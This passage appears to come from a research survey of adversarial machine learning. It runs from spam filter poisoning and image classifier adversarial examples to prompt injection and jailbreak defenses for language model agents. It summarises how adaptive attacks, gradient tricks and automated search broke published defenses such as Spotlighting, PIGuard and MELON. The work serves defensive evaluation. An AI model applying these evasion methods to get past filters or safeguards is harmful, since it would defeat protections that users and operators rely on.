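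Nelson and colleagues tested a defense that measured how each new message would affect the filter's accuracy and rejected those that clearly reduced it. In a small preliminary experiment, it caught every message in the broad attack and rejected no ordinary spam. It could not detect the narrow attack, because the damage would appear only when the targeted email arrived. Razor's trust system dealt with a related problem by judging the people who supplied the data, but in these attacks honest users labeled the messages correctly.

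### Why email stayed usable

Besides checking the words in a message, mail providers could keep a record of each sender's behavior, and a new message does not erase a bad record. Prakash told Haskins that such reputations need identities, which email originally lacked. Several systems now supply them. SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, list the servers that may send its mail, and DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that the recipient's provider can check. DMARC builds on both and lets the domain owner specify how providers should handle mail that fails. Authenticated mail can still be spam, since a spammer can register a domain and authenticate it properly, but the spammer needs a new domain once the old one has a bad reputation.

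Prakash expected spammers to switch domains quickly, and argued that reputation systems had to react fast enough to make registering new domains too expensive. He was more worried about spammers who hijacked computers with good reputations. Kanich and colleagues write that blacklists of known spamming computers had already pushed spammers to send mail through other people's machines, which led to large botnets such as Storm. Email providers could respond by limiting how much mail an unfamiliar sender may deliver, much as AI companies can limit accounts and check identities. According to Leave Me Alone, a vendor of email tools, Google now tells bulk senders to authenticate their mail and keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.1%.

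These measures matter because most spam is sent for profit. A spammer makes money only if *q* × *s* × *v* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the share of messages that reach an inbox, *s* is the chance that a message in an inbox leads to a sale, *v* is the profit on a sale before the cost of sending, and *c* is the cost of sending one message. Filters reduce *q*, and blacklists and authentication can raise *c*. Graham expected filters to reduce *s* as well, by forcing spammers to tone down their pitches. A defense can therefore drive a spammer out of business even if it lets some spam through.

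Kanich and colleagues measured several of these quantities by infiltrating Storm. They changed the links in some of the spam the botnet was already sending so that they led to a harmless copy of the spammers' website. Over 26 days, they followed almost 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. Receiving mail servers accepted about 24% of them. The emails led to 10,522 visits to the site, and 28 visitors tried to buy something, or about one for every 12 million emails. Their purchases would have brought in $2,731.88.

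That is less than $8 of revenue per million emails, even before the pharmacy and the spammer split the money. Sending a million emails through a commercial spam service cost just under $80 at the time. The researchers concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam for themselves, since nobody paying the market price could have made a profit. They estimated they had seen only about 1.5% of the botnet, and the whole campaign might have earned $3.5 million a year in revenue if it had run continuously. They also warned strongly against applying their conversion rates to other campaigns.

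Much of the spam faced defenses that did not depend on its text. Of the 40,864 infected computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist at some point. For those listed after the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, the median delay was an hour and a half. Text filters and other checks at the large providers stopped most of the remaining spam. In the researchers' test accounts, about one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox.

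Some people who send malicious email are not constrained by thin profit margins. Someone trying to break into a particular company may need only one employee to open one attachment, and can afford to spend far more than a fraction of a cent on the message.

### What the large providers report

Large providers now publish very high detection rates, but these are their own figures. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. If Gmail blocked exactly 99.9% of spam, about 14 million spam messages a day would still get through.

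Google has published similar numbers for over a decade. Van Allen (2015), in *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*, reported Google's statement that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox was spam. This measure differs from the block rate in the headline because it also depends on how much legitimate mail a person gets. Keeping the figures steady has taken a lot of work. In a security paper for its business customers, Google says that 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from day to day, so yesterday's list of hashes would miss most of today's documents. In December 2024, Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* credited a new language model, trained on spam, phishing and malware, with blocking 20% more spam. A filter that already stops 99.9% of spam cannot stop 20% more of the same mail, so the two figures must have different bases.

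Microsoft publishes rates for both kinds of error in Defender for Office 365, its email security service for organizations. Campus Technology's *Email Security Transparency Dashboard Added to Office 365 Defender* (2025) reports that Microsoft gives a miss rate of 0.003% for malicious emails and says it wrongly blocks 0.001% of clean ones. A provider can count a missed message only if somebody later recognizes it as malicious, so the true miss rate may be higher.

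Microsoft also searches for malicious messages after delivery and removes those it finds. Microsoft (2026), in a comparison of its own service with competitors' products, calls this an "increasingly critical backstop". Removing messages later gives a provider more time to learn about a new attack, but it protects only people who have not yet opened the message.

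## Why did so many defenses of image classifiers fail?

An attacker with a copy of an image classifier can calculate which pixels to change, whereas a spammer has to send test messages to learn which words a filter treats as innocent. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found, for every image they tried, a change that people could hardly see but that made the classifier give the image a wrong label. They named the altered images adversarial examples. AlexNet, then one of the best image classifiers, labeled a series of them "ostrich".

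The finding started a large field. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) counted more than 3,000 papers on these attacks and defenses since their previous survey, which covered work up to the start of 2018. Researchers proposed hundreds of defenses, and other researchers broke most of those they examined closely.

### Small changes that alter the label

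Let *f*(*x*) be the label that a classifier gives to image *x*, let *y* be the correct label, and let *r* be a change to the image. Then *x* + *r* is an adversarial example if

‖*r*‖ ≤ *ε* and *f*(*x* + *r*) ≠ *y*

Here ‖*r*‖ is the size of the change and *ε* is the largest size allowed. Many studies measure size by the largest change to any single color value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten categories, the usual limit is 8/255. Each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8.

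The limit is a proxy for the attack's invariant. On the message board, only a reader could tell whether a reworded post still announced the picnic. With images, researchers assume that a picture still shows the same thing if no color value has changed by more than 8, and a computer can check the size of the changes instantly. Researchers could therefore measure defenses precisely, but they could not test every altered picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has three color values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 in total, so about 10^3780 altered versions of it lie within the limit.

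An attack can work even if very few altered versions of an image fool the classifier, and random testing will probably miss those few. Szegedy and colleagues tested a classifier on pictures of handwritten digits with random noise added. The noise was about 16 times as strong as their adversarial changes and made the digits hard to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. It got none of the adversarial examples right.

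In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out that even linear classifiers have this problem. For example, suppose a linear classifier scales the 3,072 color values to run from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction shifts the total by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel out, and the total typically moves by only about 0.017. Knowing which way to move each value therefore lets the attacker shift the total about 55 times as far with changes of the same size.

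For a neural network, the attacker gets these directions from the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each input value would affect the network's output. Developers use gradients to train networks, but an attacker can use them to change the image by taking a small step in the harmful direction, recalculating the gradient and repeating.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients in the same way to evade detectors of malicious PDF files. They too limited how far the attacker could change each file. Removing content from a PDF was not feasible, so the attacker could only add to it. They also considered an attacker who has no copy of the detector but trains a substitute on similar files and attacks that. Szegedy and colleagues had evidence that this could work, since their adversarial examples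 often fooled networks other than the one used to make them. The share that did ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Early attempts to make networks label adversarial examples correctly mostly failed, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers to take this approach. They tested the detectors against three kinds of attacker: one who did not know there was a detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew its design but not its parameters.

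Two of the detectors worked much like a learned signature, because their designers trained a network to tell ordinary images from adversarial examples made with known attacks. When Carlini and Wagner trained these detectors on a stronger attack, the detectors caught at least 98% of new adversarial examples made with it on handwritten digits. A static evaluation would have stopped at that result, but Carlini and Wagner then aimed the attack at the classifier and the detector together. It succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger than before. An attacker who did not know the models' parameters still succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the detectors did badly even against an attacker unaware of them, since catching 70% of adversarial examples meant also flagging 40% of ordinary images.

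Another detector relied on a statistical difference between ordinary and adversarial images of digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border pixels, which were almost always black because the dataset's makers had centered each digit in a larger frame. Existing attacks slightly changed every pixel, including those at the border, and the detector picked up the border changes. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border alone. The difference did not appear in CIFAR-10, where pictures fill the frame.

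The most effective detector switched off parts of the network at random, repeated the classification many times and flagged images for which the answers varied. It caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a much stronger defense. Instead, they found a numerical problem in their search, reformulated it and then succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, they had to change images about five times as much as for an unprotected network, although people still could not see the changes. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

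"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" concluded that there were "no known intrinsic properties" that set adversarial examples apart from ordinary images. Each detector relied on a property of the attacks that existed at the time, and attackers could remove that property and still fool the classifier. This result covers ten designs and does not rule out a working detector, although a later proof relates the difficulty of detection to that of classification.

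### Defenses that hid the gradient

By 2018, researchers routinely tested new defenses with gradient-based attacks, and some defenses seemed to withstand them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examines the nine papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker but offered no proof. In seven of them, the apparent robustness depended on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, which means the defense kept the attacker from getting a useful gradient but did not remove the adversarial examples.

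A defense can stop an attacker from following the gradient to images that fool the classifier, even though those images still exist. It can round the color values, which makes the gradient zero or undefined. It can alter each image at random, so that a gradient calculated for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. It can also pass the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes too large to use.

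An attacker can recover a usable direction in each of these cases, for example by calculating the gradient of a smooth approximation to the staircase or by averaging over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues used such methods to break six of the seven defenses completely, reducing their accuracy under attack to between 0% and 9%. They partly broke the seventh, which still labeled 55% of the attacked images correctly. They attributed the remaining accuracy to imperfections in how the defense worked in practice, since its underlying principle gave no protection.

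One of the six defenses randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack that covered more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by sampling the choices, and accuracy fell to zero. They argued that limiting an attacker to a few thousand steps of computation makes no sense, because a defense that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust.

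Athalye and colleagues also described signs that the attack used to test a defense may be too weak. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if black-box attacks work better, something is wrong with the white-box attack. An attacker with no limit on the size of the change can replace the whole image, so the attack should always succeed. If random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based search missed, the search has failed. These checks help testers tell a weak attack from a strong defense, since both produce the same result in an ordinary evaluation.

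### Thirteen defenses tested by their own designers

Researchers acted on much of this criticism. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of defenses whose designers tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), each to illustrate a different idea, and reported the result for every defense they selected. Almost all of the designers had attempted an adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses.

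The table gives results for some defenses from the 2018 and 2020 studies. Each figure is the share of CIFAR-10 images that the defended system handled correctly when an attack could change each pixel value by at most about 8/255.

| Defense | What it does | Original kind of test | Improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Converts each color value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
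| PixelDefend | Moves each image toward a more typical one | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network | 50% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains a separate detector for each category | 55% | 37% |

Not all of these defenses were worthless. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to show that the original tests had overstated robustness, which they could do without reducing accuracy to zero, and they thought some of the underlying ideas might still have merit. But most of the thirteen defenses did no better than a baseline model without the defense. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of every defense before submitting the paper. One group did not reply, and all the others agreed that the attacks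 worked.

The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the adaptive attacks the designers had tried. The testing had gone wrong in two main ways.

Some attacks failed for reasons that had nothing to do with robustness. K-Winners-Take-All deliberately makes the network's output jump with tiny changes in the image, so the gradient at one point gives no information about nearby points. Its designers also tried adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy of the network, and treated these as the strongest possible black-box attack. But such copies can differ a lot internally, and Tramèr and colleagues say even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time. Averaging the gradient over a small region around the image broke the defense.

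Other attacks never properly targeted the new part of the defense. Designers often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense, without adapting it to their own. Even a purpose-built attack could be aimed at the wrong goal. In the system with a detector for each category, an attacker has to fool only the detector for the label the classifier assigns. The designers tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong labels at once, and so wasted much of the small change they could make to an image on detectors that did not matter. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defense to resist their attacks because it was so well tested.

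Weak attacks also reduced robustness when designers used them in adversarial training. A network reached over 40% accuracy under attack with adversarial training alone, but only 32% with ME-Net added. The attack used to train the network with ME-Net was too weak to find the worst cases, so the network did not learn to resist them. Athalye and colleagues had found the same problem with thermometer encoding, where adding it to adversarial training reduced accuracy under attack from about 50% to 30%.

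Better methods cannot fully remove another weakness of designers testing their own defenses. When an attack fails, the designer has the result they hoped for and little reason to keep looking. An outsider wants to break the defense and needs only one attack that works. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks always need tailoring to the defense and cannot be automated, but this view has since come into question because AI models can write and test attacks.

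### A trap for known ways of attacking

In 2020, Shawn Shan and colleagues built a defense that was almost literally signature-based. It used a "honeypot", a deliberate weakness meant to attract attackers. During training they gave the network a backdoor, a hidden pattern that reliably causes a wrong label when someone adds it to an image. An attacker looking for an easy way to change the label tends to find the backdoor or something like it. The designers recorded the network's average internal response to images containing the pattern, and called this record a signature. The defense rejected any new image that produced a response too similar to the signature.

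A honeypot defense is cleverer than storing old attacks because the defender chooses in advance what the attacks will look like. It works only as long as attackers search in the usual way. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) describes an attack that looks for images that fool the classifier without resembling the signature.

Such detectors are usually scored by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless image. Perfect detection gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The designers had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks, and 0.76 against the strongest adaptive attacks they tried, which were allowed changes 6.3 times as large as the original limit. Carlini kept to the original limit and reduced the AUC to 0.46, then to 0.02 with an improved attack,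 which means the detector almost always rated an attack as less suspicious than a harmless image. When set to flag 10% of harmless images, it caught none of the improved attacks.

Keeping the signature secret did not help because the defense relies on ordinary adversarial examples resembling the signature. An attacker can generate such examples, average the network's responses to them and get a good estimate of the signature.

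The work took two and a half hours, from first opening the code to the final result, and Carlini published a screen recording of it. He wrote that this was typical. His first attack used the same formulation that the designers had tried without success, and he could not explain why theirs had failed. His attack broke only the basic version of the defense. The designers then added more randomness and layers to counter it, and Carlini did not test the amended version.

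### Training against the worst case

Two of the nine defenses from 2018 did not depend on obfuscated gradients. Both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either one's accuracy below what its designers had claimed. The better-known one, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, still labeled 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Ordinary training looks for the parameters *θ* that make the average loss as small as possible, where the loss *ℓ* measures how wrong the model is about an image. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that make the average loss small after an attacker has done their worst to each image:

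minimize over *θ* the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ maximum over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *ℓ*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the change *δ*, within the limit, that most worsens the current model's performance on an image *x* with correct label *y*. The outer part adjusts the model to do better on these altered images. Because the adjusted model has different weaknesses, the computer has to search for new attacks at every training step.

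A spam filter retrained on reported spam learns only from attacks that somebody happened to use. In adversarial training, the developer instead specifies a whole set of possible attacks, here all changes up to size *ε*, and repeatedly searches for the worst one. If the search is good, a model's success against the attacks found is evidence that it will resist the rest of the set too. The training gives little protection against attacks outside the set. Athalye and colleagues note that training against changes that are small by one measure gives only limited robustness to changes that are small by another.

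The search also takes a lot of computation. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried mixing adversarial examples into the training data, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy wrote that this was not practical at first because each example took too much computation to generate. Later methods are faster, but a ten-step search still makes training take roughly eleven times as much computation.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its CIFAR-10 scores in April 2026, for changes of up to 8/255, included these:

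| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leading model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Model with a mathematical guarantee (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% |

Mądry and colleagues' method still scores close to its 2018 result of 47%, so years of stronger attacks have lowered its score only slightly. The leading model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, also uses adversarial training, but it is much larger and was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images, 5,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 contains. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it in first place in June.

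Even so, the attacks change the label of about 21% of the images that the leading model would otherwise get right. That may be tolerable if an attacker needs one particular image to be misclassified. But if any of ten images would do, and their chances are independent, at least one will work about 91% of the time. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the leading model's accuracy is 75.22% on ordinary images and only 42.66% under attack, according to RobustBench.

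AutoAttack generates new adversarial examples for each model but always uses the same methods, so it can fail to account for what is new in a defense. RobustBench therefore invites researchers to submit better attacks. MeanSparse, which adds a processing step to the leading model, scored 75.28% with AutoAttack and would have taken first place. An attack adapted to that step reduced its score to 73.10%, slightly below the leading model's. Another model, which had an unusual design, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers used adversarial examples made for its underlying model.

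How much ordinary accuracy a robust model loses depends on which unprotected model it is compared with. The leading robust model is only about one percentage point behind the unprotected model on the leaderboard, but that unprotected model is far from the best available. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with unprotected ones. The best unprotected model labels 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the leading robust model makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on ordinary images. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 12 points behind the best unprotected model. The average gap fell to 7.6 points when Bunzel compared models of the same or a similar design, which is a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. On ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs, the ten most robust models averaged 77.9% on ordinary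 images, and the best unprotected model reached 91%.

### Defenses with a proof

Someone may still find a better attack on an adversarially trained model. A certified defense rules this out, within stated limits, by mathematical proof. One of the best-known methods is randomized smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies all the copies and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability *p*, and *p* is more than half, then no change smaller than *R* can alter the system's answer:

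*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is now its straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the color values. The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the vote cannot shift far.

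Suppose *σ* is 0.25, on a scale where color values run from 0 to 1, and 99% of noisy copies get the same label. Then *R* is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. No attacker can change the answer with a smaller alteration, whatever their method or knowledge. But an alteration of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by less than 3 steps out of 255, while attackers on the leaderboard may change each value by up to 8. More noise can extend the guarantee but also makes the pictures harder to classify.

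The certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same. That answer may be wrong, and the certificate does not cover larger changes or other kinds of change, such as rotating the picture. The system also estimates *p* from noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%, and each certificate can require thousands of classifications.

The certified model in the table uses a different kind of proof, which covers the leaderboard's limit of 8/255. The proof guarantees a correct label for 32.24% of the test images, and the best known attack leaves 32.64% correct, so the model's accuracy under the strongest possible attack within that limit is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But the model mislabels more than half of ordinary images. The leading uncertified model is far more accurate on both ordinary and attacked images, but there is no guarantee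 that its accuracy under attack will hold against new attacks.

### Do real attackers change pixels?

Justin Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that real attackers seldom have to keep their changes too small to see. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, cover part of it or choose another picture. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, concede much of this, writing that adversarial examples have mostly remained a "theoretical curiosity" and that simpler tricks, such as putting stickers on objects, often achieve the same result.

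The objection is a good reason not to read a RobustBench score as a forecast of security in use. But the defenses that failed would also be unsafe against an attacker with more freedom, because an attacker who can make any change can also make a tiny one. The restricted problem is a useful, simple test case because everyone can agree on what counts as an attack and measure the result. A defense method should pass it before anyone relies on that method for spam or malware, where it is much harder to define which changes keep an attack working. Passing would still not be enough, since most real attackers are not limited to the changes the defender trained against.

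The reply is weaker for defenses that nobody claimed would stop a white-box attacker. A company can keep its model's parameters secret, limit queries and close suspicious accounts, and few attackers will bother to calculate pixel changes if cropping the image works. Experiments can partly show how much protection secrecy gives, and recent results are not encouraging.

Zhang and colleagues made adversarial images using only publicly available vision models and a basic method known for years. Without access to the target models' parameters, they tested the images on commercial AI models that can discuss pictures, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify people or miss sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. In other demonstrations, a model labeled a real news photograph as fake or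 recommended a product the attacker chose.

In several of these cases, the attacker does need the change to be nearly invisible. People who ask an AI model to check a photograph assume it is responding to the picture they see, and a visible alteration would warn them. Zhang and colleagues also point out that training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help here, because the model answers honestly about an image it has misread.

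## Do defenses of language models fail in the same way?

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replacing one token may change the answer completely or not at all. The gradient methods that broke image classifiers are therefore slow and unreliable on text. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that skilled people still routinely did better than these methods by trial and error.

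Without a strong automatic attack, developers of defenses relied on weaker tests. Many tested their defense on a published collection of jailbreaks or prompt injections that had worked on earlier models. Others ran a general-purpose attack program with little compute and did not adapt it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues considered these tests worse than those used on image classifiers a decade earlier.

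### Attacking twelve defenses again

In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions put much more effort into attacking twelve published defenses. They used gradient methods, reinforcement learning (which trains an attacking model by rewarding its successes), an automated search in which a language model revises the most promising attempts, and a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an attack can fool the classifiers that usually score such tests.

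The designers of most of the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an AI agent reads messages and files and acts on them with software tools. A prompt injection succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's instruction. The table covers two of the models that Nasr and colleagues tested with the defenses. The static attack is a fixed template that comes with AgentDojo. The last column shows how many user tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defense in place.

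| Defense | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
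| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense. A developer who tested a defense on that model using only the static attack would have reported a perfect score even if the defense did nothing.

**Prompting.** The simplest defenses add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted instructions from outside material, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material so that the model still follows it. On a model already trained to resist injections, the static attack got past Spotlighting only 1% of the time, but the search succeeded 99% of the time. Contestants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. A third defense, RPO, is meant to stop jailbreaks by adding an instruction automatically optimized to block known attacks, but reinforcement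 learning still succeeded 98% of the time and a gradient method 96%. All three defenses depend on the model giving their text more weight than the attacker's, which is not guaranteed. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without these defenses.

Developers can also train the model itself to resist existing attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign teach a model to treat outside material as data and ignore any instructions in it, and Circuit Breakers trains a model against jailbreaks. All three use attacks generated by fixed rules and optimization programs. AgentDojo's static attacks reportedly succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while the search succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and Circuit Breakers.

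**Filter models.** A detector can check text before it reaches the model. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained to tell known attacks from harmless text, so they work much like learned signatures. The fourth detector, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and at least 90% of the time against the other three. Many of the successful injections read like routine office instructions, which a detector cannot block without also blocking real ones. With PIGuard in place, the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubted that PIGuard would still do better than the other detectors if it were adjusted to an acceptable false positive rate.

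**Secret knowledge.** The last two defenses rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel tells a separate model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has presumably given it other instructions. Nasr and colleagues still got the protected system to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the outside material must have caused it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, because some of the injections it found happened to work only in the first run. With a full description of the defense, it succeeded 95% of the time. MELON thus depended partly on keeping its design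 secret, which Kerckhoffs's principle warns against, and the search usually succeeded even without knowing the design.

### What a fixed set of attacks teaches

Nasr and colleagues explain the failure of the trained models by comparing them with image classifiers. A model trained on a fixed set of attacks learns to resist those attacks, but not later ones designed with the defense in mind. Adversarial training gave image classifiers some lasting robustness because every training step included a search for new attacks against the current model.

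He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested whether automatically generated attacks would make better training material. They used reinforcement learning to produce attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and added them to the usual fixed set. The attack generator soon settled on two patterns that worked and kept producing variations of them. After training, the success rate of a family of attacks the model had not seen rose slightly, from 25.7% to 30.7%. An adaptive search still succeeded in 40% of cases.

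They then rewarded the generator for finding new kinds of attack as well as successful ones. The adaptive search succeeded in 17.5% of cases against a model trained on the varied attacks, compared with 50% against a model trained only on fixed attacks. When they also trained the model to check whether each action served the user's request, the rate fell to 7.5%. The test had only 40 cases, so 7.5% represents three successful attacks. Even so, the large drop from 50% supports the view that variety in the training attacks matters more than their number.

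Static tests can also become easier over time because developers train new models on well-known attacks. *AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on another defense against prompt injection, reports that leading commercial models often resisted the most familiar injection templates but failed against less familiar ones, sometimes more readily than weaker models did. The paper suggests that the models had probably been trained on the familiar templates. If so, a low attack success rate on an old test mainly shows that the model's training data included those attacks.

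### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared the contestants with the automated search on 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a defense and a model. At least one contestant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 attempts per scenario.

The comparison favors the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and a single success was enough, whereas the search had only one run. Results varied a lot between runs, so several runs would probably have done better. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. So in 2025 the search was already about as good as a determined individual, though a crowd still found attacks it missed.

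In one of the contest's tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. That would have been a good defense against someone who tries once or twice. But if attempts are independent, an attacker with a 0.4% chance each time would still have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts.

For several other defenses, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defense than without it. This is weak evidence that those defenses made attacks easier, because contestants differed widely in skill and chose how much effort to put into each challenge.

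### How much help the attackers had

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to test whether a defense could be broken at all, not measure how much effort that would take. But the extra computing power explains little of the result on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where successful searches took a median of 13 to 46 attempts, depending on the defense.

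Real attackers may struggle to make even a few dozen attempts. Someone who plants a prompt injection in an email usually cannot see how the recipient's agent responds. But they can practice on their own account with the same product, much as crypting services test malware on purchased copies of antivirus software.

The search also received each detector's confidence score, which an operator can hide. Contestants saw only what the agent did, and did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. They still found hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors, so hiding the score would not be enough to make these detectors safe.

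Attack success rates are not a fair way to rank the twelve defenses, because Nasr and colleagues used different test sets and attacks for different defenses, usually following each designer's original evaluation. They also attacked most defenses one at a time, while a company might use several together. The few combinations they tested gave discouraging results. With PIGuard in place, the search succeeded 61% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B and 64% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which is the same model with added training against injections.

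GPT-5 Mini is the main exception to the pattern. Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate on that model from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard reduced it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would overcome this resistance too, but did not test it.

They also left out defenses that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside material. Injections cannot change such a plan, so the attack would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios, though an agent restricted like this can do fewer tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for defenses that control an agent's actions from outside the model, using an attacker who knows the defenses' rules. The paper warns that researchers will be repeating their earlier mistake if these defenses also turn out to fail.

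### Repeating the tests

Later experiments by other groups found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. *AttriGuard* reports results from an adapted version of the search by Nasr and colleagues, with up to 200 attempts on each of 61 AgentDojo cases. On a Gemini 2.5 model, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 5% with static attacks to 52% with the search, and against MELON from 0% to 82%. With 500 attempts, the rates reached 57% and 90%, respectively.

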